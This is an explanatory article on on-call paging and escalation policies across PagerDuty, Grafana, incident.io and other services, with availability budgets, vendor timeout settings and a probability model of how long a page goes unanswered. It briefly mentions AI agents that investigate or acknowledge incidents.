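# Escalation to backup responders in on-call work, and what an AI agent should do when nobody answers

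## On-call duty and the path of a page

On-call duty means being available, often outside working hours, to deal with urgent problems. Doctors did it long before programmers. One of the first practical paging services opened in New York in 1950 for physicians, who carried a 200-gram receiver that worked within 25 miles of a single transmitter. In computing, the people on call are mostly the engineers who build or run a website, a payment system or an email service. At Google they are site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail working. *Being an On-Call Engineer* (Spadaccini and Guliani, 2015) describes how Google organises the duty, and the company later turned the article into a book chapter, *Being On-Call*. According to the chapter, an engineer on call can start work on live systems within minutes, and the team agrees the exact time limit with the system's owners.

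### One fault at three in the morning

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop releases new checkout code overnight, and at 3 a.m. the code starts to fail. Customers who press the payment button get an error.

The shop runs a monitoring system, software that continuously collects numbers about other software. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends measuring at least four things: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full. An engineer has written a rule that sets a limit on failed payments. At 3:02 failures pass that limit, and the monitoring system sends an alert, a message that something may be wrong.

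A page is an alert sent to a particular person who has to respond at once. Most alerts can wait until morning, and those go to a ticket queue or an inbox. Google wants engineers to reserve pages for urgent conditions that a person can act on and that already affect users or soon will. It rules out paging anybody because "something seems a bit weird". Pages interrupt people's work, evenings and sleep, and people who get too many start to ignore them.

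Failed payments meet that standard, so the alert goes to a paging service, which holds the duty roster and looks up who is on call. A responder is anyone a page can reach. PagerDuty sells such a service, and its help page *Incidents* says that the service opens a record of the problem, assigns it to the responder on duty, and contacts that person through their chosen channels. O'Farrell (2013), in *Who's On Call?*, gives a typical set of choices: a phone notification immediately, a text message two minutes later, and a phone call five minutes after that.

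The shop's engineer sleeps through the notification, but the text message wakes her at 3:04 and she presses a button on her phone. This acknowledgement signals that she has taken the page and stops the service from contacting anyone else.

Her next steps would look much the same at most large technology companies. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* (2017), a magazine survey of more than thirty of them, including Amazon, Facebook and Netflix, found nearly identical routines, almost all of them manual. The engineer first does triage, working out roughly what is broken, how badly, and who can repair it. Often it is someone else, whom she has to bring in. The next step is mitigation, which means stopping the harm to customers without looking for the underlying cause. By 3:07 she has her laptop open and can see that the failures began with the new release. She restores the previous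 version, which is called a rollback, and at 3:17 customers can pay again.

The defect is still in the new code. Her colleagues find it the next day, write and test a fix, release it with the usual care, and review what went wrong.

### Why response is measured in minutes

Responders have to hurry because companies set a target for availability, the share of time that a service works. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) report in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that most Google services aim for 99.99%. They see no point in aiming for 100%, because a user's own laptop, wifi and internet provider fail far more often than the service does, so the user wouldn't notice the difference.

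A quarter of 90 days has 129,600 minutes. A target of 99.99% leaves 0.01% of them for failure, which is 12.96 minutes. Google's *Availability Table* does the same sum for other targets:

| Availability target | Downtime allowed per quarter | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 21.6 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 2.16 hours | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 12.96 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 1.30 minutes | 5.26 minutes |

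From the third row, Google concludes that an engineer on call for such a service has to react within minutes, "strictly speaking, 13 minutes". Google calls the example simplistic. The 13-minute limit is also generous, because an engineer who took that long to react would have used up the quarter's allowed downtime before starting the repair.

Treynor and colleagues work out a more realistic yearly budget. Their imaginary service can be down for 53 minutes a year. It depends on five other services, each of which may fail for 0.001% of the year, and together those could cause 26 minutes of downtime. That leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults. They expect one total outage and three partial ones, each confined to one of the service's five separate sections. Each partial outage counts as a fifth of a total one, so the four add up to 1.6 full outages, and 27 divided by 1.6 gives about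 17 minutes for each. They allot 2 minutes for detecting the fault and sending the alert, 5 for the responder to start investigating, and 10 for mitigation.

The night at the online shop followed this schedule exactly. If every payment failed from 3:00 to 3:17, the shop still exceeded a quarterly downtime allowance of 12.96 minutes by about four minutes and used about a third of the yearly one. The schedule also leaves no extra time for a page that nobody answers. If the first responder doesn't answer within five minutes and a second responder then gets another five, the time left for the repair falls from ten minutes to five.

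Rollbacks are popular for the same reason. According to Google's *On-Call*, building a corrected version of the software can take longer than the whole quarter's downtime allowance, while the old version is already available. At a 99.999% availability target, even a manual rollback is too slow, because the allowance is under 80 seconds a quarter, less time than many people need to wake up and respond. Google suggests that a system with that target may have to repair itself.

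Counting downtime in minutes is a simplification, though. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that Google usually counts the share of requests that succeed, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. By that measure, a fault that breaks one payment in ten uses up the allowance a tenth as fast, so the 13 minutes become about 130. A fault at three in the morning, when few people are shopping, also uses less of the allowance per minute than the same fault at noon. Responding quickly still matters, but it matters most for faults that take down everything at a busy hour.

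Google gives two typical response targets: 5 minutes for services that people use directly or that are otherwise highly time-critical, and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. With a 5-minute target, for example for a network outage that is costing revenue, Google expects the engineer to keep a charged, connected laptop within arm's reach for the entire shift. She can't travel and must coordinate closely with her backup responder. With a 30-minute target, for example for a stuck system that processes customer orders in batches, she can run a quick errand. Failing backups for a product that hasn't launched yet result in a ticket for working hours, not a page.

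A 5-minute target is tight even for someone who does everything right. Under the notification settings in O'Farrell's example, the phone call comes 7 minutes after the page begins, so an engineer who wakes up only for phone calls would always miss the target.

### From shared pagers to hosted services

Early arrangements had no backup responder for an unanswered page. Scott (1997), in *Automating 24x7 Support Response To Telephone Requests*, describes the "pass the pager" scheme at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where people took turns carrying one pager for a week or a month. Two people had to meet to hand it over, the phone system could forward calls to only one pager, and callers had no way of knowing if that pager was broken or out of range. Scott's group built a replacement from two modems and a schedule file, partly because their first search for commercial products found nothing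 under $100,000. Large companies wrote their own tools or relied on staff. At the hosting company Loudcloud in 2001, as O'Farrell remembers it, a small team watched alerts on big screens around the clock, paged the administrator on duty, and worked from written rosters and escalation schedules. Solomon (2019), in *A Decade of Duty*, recalls that engineers at Amazon carried physical pagers supported by an in-house tool, and that he and two former Amazon colleagues got the idea for PagerDuty from that tool. Their first version, released in August 2009, ran over the internet and could try a primary, a secondary and a tertiary responder in turn. By 2012 the service was alerting one person at a time and moving on if no one acknowledged the alert, as SiliconANGLE (2012) reported. O'Farrell gave 20 minutes as an example of the wait before the secondary is alerted.

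Solomon also writes that before PagerDuty, alerts went to everyone on a team at once, so some people became heroes and others left the work to them. He co-founded the company and O'Farrell invested in it, so both had reason to describe the earlier years as chaotic. But Scott, who had nothing to sell, made similar complaints in 1997.

On July 31, 2026, PagerDuty opened early access to a software agent that customers can put on call (*SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access*, 2026). The agent starts investigating when the page goes out, and PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* specifies that it works in parallel with the human responders and does not replace them.

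### Delivered, acknowledged, fixed

A page reaching a phone, a person acknowledging it, and the fault going away are three separate events. They are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the next.

Delivery is the weakest of the three. A one-way pager has no transmitter, so the sender cannot learn whether the message arrived. Modern services give the sender more information, but a phone that has received a message may be lying face down in another room. When the system used by Scott's group made voice calls, it could not reliably detect whether a call had succeeded, and one engineer recorded an introduction long enough to outlast the greeting on his own answering machine.

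An acknowledgement is better evidence, since somebody had to act, but it doesn't prove that anyone is working on the problem. In PagerDuty's terms, the person who acknowledges takes ownership of the problem and stops the search for anyone else. That person may have pressed the button half asleep and fallen back to sleep. PagerDuty therefore reopens an acknowledged problem and resumes paging if it isn't fixed within a set period. It also has a command for undoing an accidental acknowledgement. The acknowledgement doesn't have to come from a person. Microsoft offers an agent that acknowledges PagerDuty incidents within seconds of the alert, which under PagerDuty's rules would stop the search even if everyone on the roster were asleep.

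Repair comes in two stages. At the shop, customers could pay again at 3:17, but the defect remained until the next day. Netflix told Increment that it counts an incident as stabilised once customers can use the service again, perhaps with "some duct tape and bailing wire in place", and as resolved only after further work to prevent a repeat. Neither stage depends on anyone's acknowledgement of the page. Engineers mostly judge progress from graphs. Slack, for example, compared the number of live connections with the number just before the incident and at the same time a day and a week earlier.

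The distinction affects how companies measure an outage's length. In Increment's account, the clock starts when the engineer acknowledges the page and stops when customers no longer feel the problem. Treynor and colleagues start theirs when the malfunction starts, because that is when it begins to affect users. If the shop's engineer acknowledges at 3:04, the outage lasts 13 minutes on the first clock and 17 on the second. If she had slept until 3:40 and then taken the same 13 minutes, the second clock would show 53 minutes but the first would still show 13, so a company that used only the first would not see how long its pages went unanswered.

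Paging services keep trying people until someone acknowledges the page, whether or not the earlier messages arrived. Passing an unanswered page to the next responder is called escalation. Having a second engineer on duty does not guarantee escalation. Google notes that some teams use the secondary to catch pages the primary misses, while others give the secondary the non-urgent work and leave every page to the primary. A team that wants unanswered pages to escalate has to write an ordered list of whom to page and how long to wait for each person. This list is called an escalation policy, each step is a level, and the wait at each level is the escalation timeout.

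## How an escalation policy runs, step by step

The software that carries out an escalation policy follows a short algorithm. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* sets out nearly all of it for the company's own service, which calls the record of a problem an incident. Every monitored system has exactly one policy, though several systems can share the same one. In outline, the algorithm is:

```
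when a monitoring system reports a fault:
    if nobody is on duty at any level:
        create no incident, and stop
    create an incident and save a copy of the policy
    do the following 1 + R times:       (R = number of repeats, 0 to 9)
        for each level, in order:
            if nobody is on duty here, go straight to the next level
            page everyone on duty at this level
            wait for an acknowledgement or the end of the timeout
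            if someone acknowledges, stop
    leave the incident with the last responder, and stop paging
```

The policy pages the first level immediately. The timeout that a customer sets for each level is the number of minutes its responders have to act, and it doesn't delay their page. PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings* describes a separate feature that can delay notifications by 2 to 15 minutes in case the fault clears by itself. Later levels are paged only after all the earlier timeouts run out. If the timeouts for three levels are t1, t2 and t3, the policy pages the secondary at t1 and the tertiary at t1 + t2, and a full pass takes t1 + t2 + t3.

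PagerDuty recommends at least two levels and sets these limits:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Default escalation timeout | 30 minutes |
| Shortest timeout, one target at the level | 1 minute |
| Shortest timeout, several targets | 3 minutes |
| Most levels in a policy | 20 |
| Most repeats of a policy | 9 |
| Most targets at a level | 5 or 50, depending on the price plan |

A target is either a named person or a duty schedule.

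With the default timeout, if the online shop's engineer had slept through her page, her backup would have heard nothing until 3:32. By then, a total outage would have used up more than twice the quarterly downtime allowance at 99.99%. A policy with the maximum 20 levels takes 10 hours to run once at the default timeout, and the maximum nine repeats bring the total to 100 hours. Real policies are shorter. GitLab, which makes software for developers, publishes one that gives each of two named people 10 minutes to acknowledge the page and repeats five times if neither does. Each of them could get six pages in a search lasting at least two hours.

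An incident in progress keeps using the copy of the policy saved when it started, even if someone edits the policy. A manager may notice at 3:20 that nobody is answering and add another engineer to the policy. To bring that engineer into the current incident, the manager has to reassign the incident to the same policy, which makes the service save a fresh copy.

The algorithm applies only to high-urgency incidents. Incidents are high-urgency by default, but customers can mark a system's incidents as low-urgency, and PagerDuty never moves those to the next level automatically, however long they go unanswered.

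### One policy, three outcomes

*Escalation Policies*, from the competing service PagerTree, gives a three-level example. Alice has 5 minutes to answer, Bob has 10 and Charlie has 15, and the policy doesn't repeat.

| Minute | Alice acknowledges | Alice rejects the page | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service pages Alice | The service pages Alice | The service pages Alice |
| 1 | Alice acknowledges and the search ends | Alice rejects, and the service pages Bob | |
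| 2 | | Bob acknowledges and the search ends | |
| 5 | | | The service pages Bob |
| 15 | | | The service pages Charlie |
| 30 | | | The service gives up |

Rejecting a page is much more useful than ignoring it because it brings in the next responder sooner. Alice's rejection brought Bob in at minute 1 instead of minute 5. PagerTree's quiet mode can reject pages automatically, so a responder who has asked not to be disturbed doesn't delay the escalation. When several people share a level, they must all reject the page for it to escalate early.

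In PagerDuty, the closest a responder can come to rejecting a page is to press an Escalate button or text back a code. PagerDuty's *Reassign Incidents* explains that the code passes the incident to the next person on call in the policy. In Grafana, a monitoring product that includes paging, anyone with permission to acknowledge the alert can escalate it on Alice's behalf and skip the rest of the wait. A confirmation screen first shows whom Grafana will page next.

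### After the last unanswered page

If the policy in the example had one repeat, the service would page Alice again at minute 30. Without a repeat, PagerTree marks the alert as dropped, while PagerDuty leaves the incident assigned to Charlie, tries his remaining contact methods, and then stops notifying him.

The messages can stop soon after the first page. PagerDuty's *Notification Rules* suggests spacing out the messages to each responder: a notification in the phone app immediately, a phone call after one minute, then a Slack message, an email and a text message at one-minute intervals. The online shop's first page went out at 3:02 in the morning, so if Charlie uses those settings, his last message goes out 19 minutes later, at 3:21. After that, the service contacts nobody, though customers still can't pay and the incident is still open under Charlie's name. Somebody could find the incident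 in the list on PagerDuty's website, but an organisation that relies on pages at night probably has nobody watching that list.

Customers can configure a better final step for alerts that nobody answers. PagerTree can hand an unanswered alert to another team after all the repeats. In its example, the alert goes to the executives at minute 30, or at minute 60 if the policy repeats once. Grafana's *Configure escalation chains* includes a sample policy for critical systems that pages the primary, then the backup, then the whole team, and then declares a critical incident, all within nine minutes.

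A policy can also end by marking the page as resolved, which hides the fact that nobody answered. *Escalation Policies*, by Datadog, another monitoring company, describes an option to do this after every level and repeat has run. This keeps the list of open pages tidy, but it records a fault that everyone ignored as fixed. A similar optional setting in PagerDuty closes incidents after a set time, even if nobody has acknowledged them. PagerDuty makes the setting compulsory, with a limit of 24 hours, for any system that has accumulated more than 100,000 open incidents.

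### Levels with nobody on duty

Duty schedules have gaps, for example when one shift ends at 8:00 and the next starts at 9:00. When a gap leaves nobody on call at a level, PagerDuty skips that level and immediately pages the next one. It also skips people whose accounts the customer has deleted.

Grafana treats notifying and waiting as separate steps. If nobody is on duty, it skips the notification but still runs an ordinary wait after it, so a five-minute wait needlessly delays the next responder's notification by five minutes. The "Wait if notified" step avoids this by waiting only if Grafana has notified at least one person since the previous wait.

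A responder who is on duty but has turned off notifications causes a worse delay, because the level isn't empty. In PagerDuty, responders who delete all their notification rules stay on the roster. The service still assigns them incidents but sends them no message, so the whole timeout passes before anyone else gets a page. The paging company incident.io avoids this problem. According to its help page *Escalation path branches*, the service skips people who have paused their notifications and moves on immediately if that leaves nobody at the level.

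If nobody is on call at any level of the policy, PagerDuty doesn't create an incident. PagerDuty's *Why Incidents Fail to Trigger* gives the example of a policy whose only schedule has one person on call from midnight to 8 a.m. A fault at any other time pages nobody and leaves no incident to find later. An employee who tries to open an incident on the website gets an error message, but when a monitoring system reports the fault, nobody is there to see an error. In the same situation, PagerTree marks the alert as dropped at minute 0, which leaves a record.

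Customers of incident.io can cover such gaps by adding a level that pages the next person due on call. If nobody is on call, that person gets the page even if their shift doesn't start until later in the week. This is an unpleasant surprise for the engineer, but probably better than nobody hearing about the fault.

### What an acknowledgement changes

When Alice acknowledges the incident, she becomes its owner and the escalation stops, but the incident stays open until somebody resolves it or the monitoring system reports that the fault has cleared.

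Someone other than the person paged can acknowledge an incident. For example, Bob may see Alice's incident on the website and acknowledge it there. PagerDuty then reassigns the incident to Bob without notifying Alice, so she may start working on a problem that he has already taken.

Phone calls make it easy to press the wrong button. During a call from Grafana, a responder can press 1 to acknowledge the fault, 2 to mark it as fixed, or 3 to silence it for 30 minutes. Someone half awake who presses 2 by mistake stops all further notifications for a fault that nobody has looked at. Pressing 3 by mistake does less damage, because the escalation restarts after 30 minutes unless the fault has cleared.

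An acknowledgement can also cover problems that the responder didn't know about. Grafana groups related alerts, and an alert that joins an already acknowledged group doesn't start an escalation. If the group began with a slow payment page and the new alert means that payments have stopped altogether, nobody is paged about it. PagerDuty's *Edit Incidents* explains that raising an incident's urgency from low to high cancels the existing acknowledgement and starts paging again. An engineer who acknowledged the incident when it was minor therefore has to acknowledge it again.

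In Incident Manager, a tool from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, an acknowledgement stops the escalation only if the customer has ticked a box for it (*Creating an escalation plan for responder engagement in Incident Manager*). Otherwise, the tool still pages the later levels. It is no longer open to new customers.

When an outage needs several teams at once, one acknowledgement may stop the paging too early. Splunk's *Use multi-responder incidents* describes a mode in which a customer can page several escalation policies together, such as those for the database, network and payments teams, and the incident counts as acknowledged only when each of them has answered.

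Despite its name, incident.io's "Everyone must ack" setting needs only one acknowledgement to keep a page from moving to the next level. The service keeps notifying the other people at that level until the timeout ends, then stops even if some of them haven't answered.

### Acknowledgements that expire

PagerDuty can put a time limit on an acknowledgement, but the limit is off by default. Unless a customer turns it on, an engineer who acknowledges a page and falls back asleep silences the incident until somebody notices it.

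If the customer has set a time limit, the incident re-triggers when it expires. The owner is paged again, and if the shift has changed, so is the person now on call. If neither responds, the escalation continues. Rootly, another paging company, announced a similar feature in *Acknowledge, Snooze, and Escalate Alerts* (2025) that pages the same responder again.

*Repeating acknowledged escalations* describes how incident.io pages people again after an acknowledgement if the monitoring system still reports the fault. The acknowledgement stops the pages and starts a timer, which customers can set to anything from 5 minutes to 4 days. If the fault clears before the timer ends, nothing more happens. If it doesn't, the service runs the whole policy again from the first level, where someone else may be on duty by then. The repetition ends 7 days after the original page, even if the fault is still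 there.

A short timer pages a sleeping engineer again sooner, but it also interrupts one who is working. With a five-minute timer, the shop's engineer, who acknowledged at 3:04, would have been paged again at 3:09 and 3:14, while she was diagnosing the fault and restoring the old version. The company offers an option that restarts the timer whenever somebody posts an update about the incident. This helps teams that post updates as they work, but an engineer working alone at night may not stop to write them and would still be paged.

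Responders can also extend the limit. PagerDuty lets them snooze an acknowledged incident for up to a week. When the snooze ends, PagerDuty notifies the engineer who set it and, if the shift has changed, the engineer now on call.

### Retrying, reassigning, paging everyone and calling in a specialist

Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?*, from the maker of the paging product Opsgenie, lists three things engineers mean by "escalation": passing an incident to someone more senior, passing it to someone with the right expertise, and having software pass it on automatically when nobody acknowledges it. The first two happen after an engineer has looked at the incident and decided that they need help, while the third happens because nobody has responded.

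Retrying means contacting the same person again, as with Charlie's five messages at one-minute intervals. Retries help if he is a heavy sleeper or has left his phone in the kitchen, but if he is on a plane, only escalation will reach someone who can act.

Retries can also conflict with the escalation timeout. PagerDuty follows a responder's notification settings only until the incident escalates. In O'Farrell's example, the phone call comes after seven minutes. With a five-minute timeout, PagerDuty would page the secondary without having phoned the primary.

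The retry setting at incident.io can cause a similar problem. A level can notify its responders between 2 and 10 times before the page moves on, and each attempt restarts the responder's sequence of messages. *Escalation path branches* warns that if the attempts are five minutes apart and the phone call is due after seven, only the last attempt will reach the call. With three attempts, the phone would first ring at minute 17. Retrying doesn't lengthen the timeout, so a level with a 15-minute limit would pass the page to someone else before the phone rang.

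Round-robin assignment shares out the work by sending incidents to different people in turn, which can look like escalation. Alice takes one incident, Bob takes the next, and so on. If Alice doesn't answer hers, it goes to the next level of the policy, not to Bob, according to PagerDuty's *Round Robin Scheduling*. Datadog works the same way. For customers who want Bob to be next, it suggests a policy with a single round-robin level that repeats at least as many times as it has targets.

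Reassignment usually means that a person decides to move the incident. If Alice reassigns a PagerDuty incident to another level or another policy, PagerDuty keeps notifying people until someone acknowledges it. If she reassigns it to one named colleague, PagerDuty stops using the policy and notifies nobody else, even if that colleague never answers. Reassigning an incident at 3 a.m. to the engineer who knows the system best therefore leaves no backup if that engineer is asleep.

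In incident.io, reassigning to a specific user also ends the original escalation and starts a new one for that user. *Reassigning escalations* describes a separate command that moves the existing escalation to its next level. A policy can also reassign a page automatically, by ending with a step that hands an unanswered page to another policy, which starts from its own first level.

A broadcast pages many people at once, so nobody has to wait for an earlier responder's timeout. In PagerDuty, a customer sets one up by listing several targets at the same level. Normally, one acknowledgement from any of them stops the escalation, and if nobody acknowledges, the page moves to the next level. PagerDuty warns that notifying too many people can create confusion about who owns the incident.

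A responder normally calls in a specialist after answering the alert. If the shop's engineer had found a damaged database instead of a bad release, she would have kept the incident and asked a database engineer to join her. PagerDuty's *Add Responders* explains that the specialist doesn't have to be on call and can accept or decline the request. The incident page shows whether they have joined, declined or not yet replied. She can also request a whole escalation policy, and PagerDuty then invites the people on call at each level until someone accepts.

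These requests don't change the incident's own escalation policy. If a specialist declines, the incident doesn't move to its next level, and if the shop engineer's acknowledgement expires, the original policy starts paging people again. If a specialist hasn't replied, the shop engineer can resend the notification by hand with the command in PagerDuty's *Renotify a Responder*, or ask somebody else.

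## How long to wait before asking the next person

A long escalation timeout leaves customers without the service for longer when the primary is asleep, while a short one can wake the secondary when the primary is already getting up to answer. To choose well, a team needs to know roughly how quickly people answer and how often they never do, but organisations publish these figures far less often than they publish their timeouts.

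### Timeouts in use

Five minutes is a common choice. PagerDuty's *Being On-Call*, a guide for its own engineers, recommends it to other teams too. The guide argues that five minutes is plenty for anyone able to respond, and that someone who hasn't acknowledged the page by then probably can't help. Engineers there can have their phones ring every minute until the page goes to the next person. The digital agency dxw also waits five minutes, and its *Support and on call* tells engineers not to feel bad about missing an alert, since the second line exists partly to cover missed alerts.

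GitLab mostly waits longer. Its *On-Call Processes and Policies* lets engineers take breaks during a shift as long as they can acknowledge a page within 15 minutes and get back to their desks shortly afterwards. *Incident Roles* applies the same 15-minute limit to alerts about GitLab.com, where the company aims for at least 99.95% availability. That target allows about 65 minutes of downtime a quarter, so one unanswered page could use up about 23% of it in 15 minutes. A 99.99% target would allow only about 13 minutes a quarter, which is less than the time GitLab gives an engineer to respond.

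PostHog, which makes analytics software, combines a short wait for each person with a longer one for the team. According to its *On-call and escalation*, a critical alert goes to one team member at a time, moving to the next every two minutes. If nobody acknowledges it within ten minutes, the company-wide engineer on call is alerted too, and the team's own engineers continue to be alerted. 2i2c, a non-profit that runs shared computing systems for researchers, is at the slow extreme. Its *Escalation policies* allows four hours for a possible outage. Under the same policies, 2i2c plans to start with a chat message and send a text message only after an hour, so a five-minute timeout would expire long before the text went out.

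| Who waits | Wait before the page moves on | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| PostHog, within a team | 2 minutes per person, 10 in all | Company-wide engineer on call, alongside the team |
| GitLab developers, weekdays | 2 minutes per person, 6 attempts | All engineering managers |
| PagerDuty's own engineers | 5 minutes | Backup, then the whole team |
| dxw | 5 minutes | Senior platform engineers |
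| GitLab, customer emergencies | 10 minutes, then 5 | Support manager, then senior support leaders |
| GitLab.com alerts | 15 minutes | Incident manager |
| GitLab security | 15 minutes | Security manager |
| 2i2c, possible outage | 4 hours | Next engineer in turn |
| 2i2c, lesser alerts | 12 hours | Next engineer in turn |

Splunk's paging product, like Grafana's ordinary wait, keeps its timer running when nobody is on duty at a level. In July 2022, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, discovered that this made every page outside business hours reach their backup group, nicknamed the batphone, five minutes late. According to the discussion in *Business hours oncall implementation delays pages to batphone by 5 minutes*, Splunk explained that some customers want this pause because a fault that clears itself in the meantime needn't wake anyone. Wikimedia didn't need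 the pause, so its engineers wrote a program that checks every 15 seconds for alerts that have paged nobody and sends them to the backup group.

The team behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, wants a pause before the first alert. Its *Technical On-Call Support* describes outside checks on the site that send an alert only after five minutes of downtime. This spares engineers alerts about many brief faults, but in a real outage it delays the fix for customers by as much as a five-minute escalation timeout would, and it does so every time, even when the primary responder answers immediately.

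Vendor advice doesn't settle how long to wait. In June, incident.io's *Escalation policy best practices* (2026) called 15 minutes the standard wait, but proposed escalating at minute six for a team that has promised to acknowledge alerts within five minutes. In August, the same company's *How to improve MTTA* (2026) proposed escalating at minute two for the same promise, because a team that escalates at or after the deadline has already missed it. The August reasoning is plainly right about the promise, but it doesn't account for how many people a two-minute timeout wakes unnecessarily.

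### How quickly people answer

The two largest sets of measurements come from companies that sell paging services, and each covers only that company's customers.

PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) reports that larger customers' mean time to acknowledge a page fell from six minutes to under four over several years of using the product. PagerDuty credits practice and better procedures, but the average may also have improved because customers who got little out of the product left. Customers whose engineers used the phone app more acknowledged pages 40 to 50% faster.

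PagerDuty's figures look better than what customers experience because they include a critical incident only if someone acknowledged it within four hours and resolved it within 24. This excludes a page that everyone slept through until morning. The report also gives the percentage of critical incidents that responders acknowledged. That would always be 100% under this definition, so PagerDuty must have used a different one for at least some of its figures.

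The other large data set is in incident.io's *Metrics beyond MTTx*, which the company announced in *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management* (March 2025). It covers more than 100,000 incidents and measures the time from the alert to the first message a person writes in the incident's chat channel. The company took the median for each customer and then the median across customers, which was 4.1 minutes for those with fewer than 250 employees, 4.4 for medium-sized ones and 4.7 for those with 1,000 or more. Overnight it took nearly twice as long. These times are usually longer than the time to acknowledge an alert, since a responder can acknowledge it in bed and write the message at a desk, and some engineers start work without writing anything.

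In the same report, 16 to 17% of the typical customer's pages moved up a level because nobody at the previous one reacted, which is a more useful number for setting a timeout. Unanswered pages are therefore fairly common among incident.io's customers, whereas GitLab writes that its own escalation policies are for "extreme and unforeseeable circumstances". incident.io blames causes such as poor phone reception, engineers who forgot they were on call, and engineers who had set up only email notifications.

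These averages can't be compared directly. *How to measure MTTA*, from incident.io, points out that one team may start the clock when the monitoring system raises the alert and another when the phone receives it, which can be minutes later.

Outside website operations, the waits are longer and vary more. *How Good is Your Data?* (2019) examined records of security incidents, 52 of which included a response time. The mean was 56 minutes, and the range was 2 to 325 minutes. These times run until the first action to limit the damage, so they include some of the work as well as the wait. In medicine, *Characteristics and Outcomes of Physician-to-Physician Telephone Consultation Programs* reviews two services in which a doctor pages a specialist, who then calls back. In one, 78% of calls got a response within ten minutes. In the other, 81.4% of calls were returned within an hour, and the rest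 took longer or were never returned. The paging procedure also matters. *Evaluating the Impact of Emergency Department Length of Stay* found that the average callback time at a military training hospital fell from 55 minutes to 20 after the hospital introduced a standard paging protocol.

### The chance that nobody has answered

A team that knows how quickly its responders answer can calculate the effect of a timeout. Let S(t) be the chance that a responder has not answered t minutes after the service pages them. S starts at 1 and falls over time, but it may never reach zero because some people never answer.

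Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the minutes at which the service pages levels 1, 2 and 3, counting from the first page. At minute t, the responder at level i has had t − sᵢ minutes, so the chance that this person is still silent is S(t − sᵢ). Nobody has answered only if every responder paged so far is silent. If they act independently, and the earlier ones can still answer after the page has moved on, the chances multiply:

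```
N(t) = S(t − s₁) × S(t − s₂) × ...     for every level with sᵢ ≤ t
```

N(t) is the chance that the page is still unanswered at minute t. The expected wait is the area under that curve:

```
expected wait = ∫ N(t) dt,     from t = 0 onwards
```

The integral gives the average wait by adding up the contributions of short slices of time. A slice lengthens the wait only if the page is still unanswered when the slice begins, so its average contribution is its length multiplied by N(t).

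For an example, suppose that each responder answers at all with probability 0.9, and that those who answer do so after an exponential delay with a mean of 3 minutes. With an exponential delay, someone who is going to answer but hasn't yet done so always has the same chance of answering in the next minute, here about 28%. Then

```
S(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−t/3)
```

which gives S(5) = 0.270, S(10) = 0.132 and S(15) = 0.106. The service pages the three levels at minutes 0, 5 and 10. By minute 10 the primary has had ten minutes and the secondary five, so the chance that neither has answered is 0.132 × 0.270, or 3.6%. By minute 15 it is 0.106 × 0.132 × 0.270, or 0.4%.

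| Minutes since the first page | One responder only | Three levels, earlier responders can still answer | Three levels, earlier responders drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| 15 | 10.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

In the last column, each responder gets only five minutes, so the chance that nobody has answered by minute 15 is 0.270 cubed. Continuing to page earlier responders cuts that risk to a fifth without waking anyone extra. PostHog's policy does this by paging the company-wide engineer alongside the team. PagerDuty's policy falls in between, because it stops messaging the primary once it pages the next person, but a primary who wakes up late can still take the incident.

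The average wait over unlimited time is infinite, because there is a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) that none of the three responders ever answers. If we stop counting after an hour, when somebody else has probably noticed, the average wait is 3.3 minutes with three levels and 8.7 minutes with a single responder. Most of the difference comes from the one incident in ten that the primary never answers.

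The example's results are close to the little data available, although it wasn't fitted to data. In the model, 27% of pages reach the second level with a five-minute timeout and 13% with a ten-minute timeout. incident.io measured 16 to 17%, which is between the two, but doesn't report which timeouts its customers had set. The model probably overestimates escalation for well-drilled teams. In it, 3.6% of pages reach a third level, whereas PagerDuty's guide mentions that its operations team had reached the third level once in its history.

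This estimate may be too optimistic for nights. If the mean delay doubles to six minutes, in line with incident.io's overnight figures, the chance that the primary has not answered after five minutes rises from 27% to 49%, and the chance that nobody at any of the three levels has answered after 15 minutes rises from 0.4% to 2.3%.

### What a shorter timeout costs

In one incident out of ten in the model, the primary never answers, so some pages to the secondary are unavoidable. The rest are needless in the sense that the primary would have answered anyway, though sometimes late. With a timeout of T minutes, the chance of a needless page to the secondary is 0.9 × e^(−T/3). The next table shows the results for 100 incidents when all three levels have the same timeout.

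| Timeout | Pages to the secondary | Of these, needless | Pages to the tertiary | Average wait, counting at most an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 74 | 64 | 42 | 2.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 56 | 46 | 19 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 27 | 17 | 4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 13 | 3 | 1 | 4.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6.3 minutes |

PagerDuty's default timeout of 30 minutes wakes almost nobody needlessly, but it lengthens the outage by at least half an hour whenever the primary doesn't answer. Cutting the timeout to five minutes saves an average of 2.9 minutes per incident and adds about 20 pages to backup responders per 100 incidents. That is worthwhile if waking someone is less bad than 15 minutes of downtime. Cutting it further to two minutes saves only another 50 seconds on average and adds about 45 more pages per 100 incidents,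 which is worthwhile only if waking someone is less bad than about two minutes of downtime.

For an online shop that can't take payments, even the second trade-off is easy to accept. But the calculation assumes that every page reports real downtime. If only one in five does, a minute of waiting does a fifth as much harm on average, while each wake-up is just as disruptive. A minute of real downtime would then have to be as bad as almost three wake-ups to justify the two-minute timeout.

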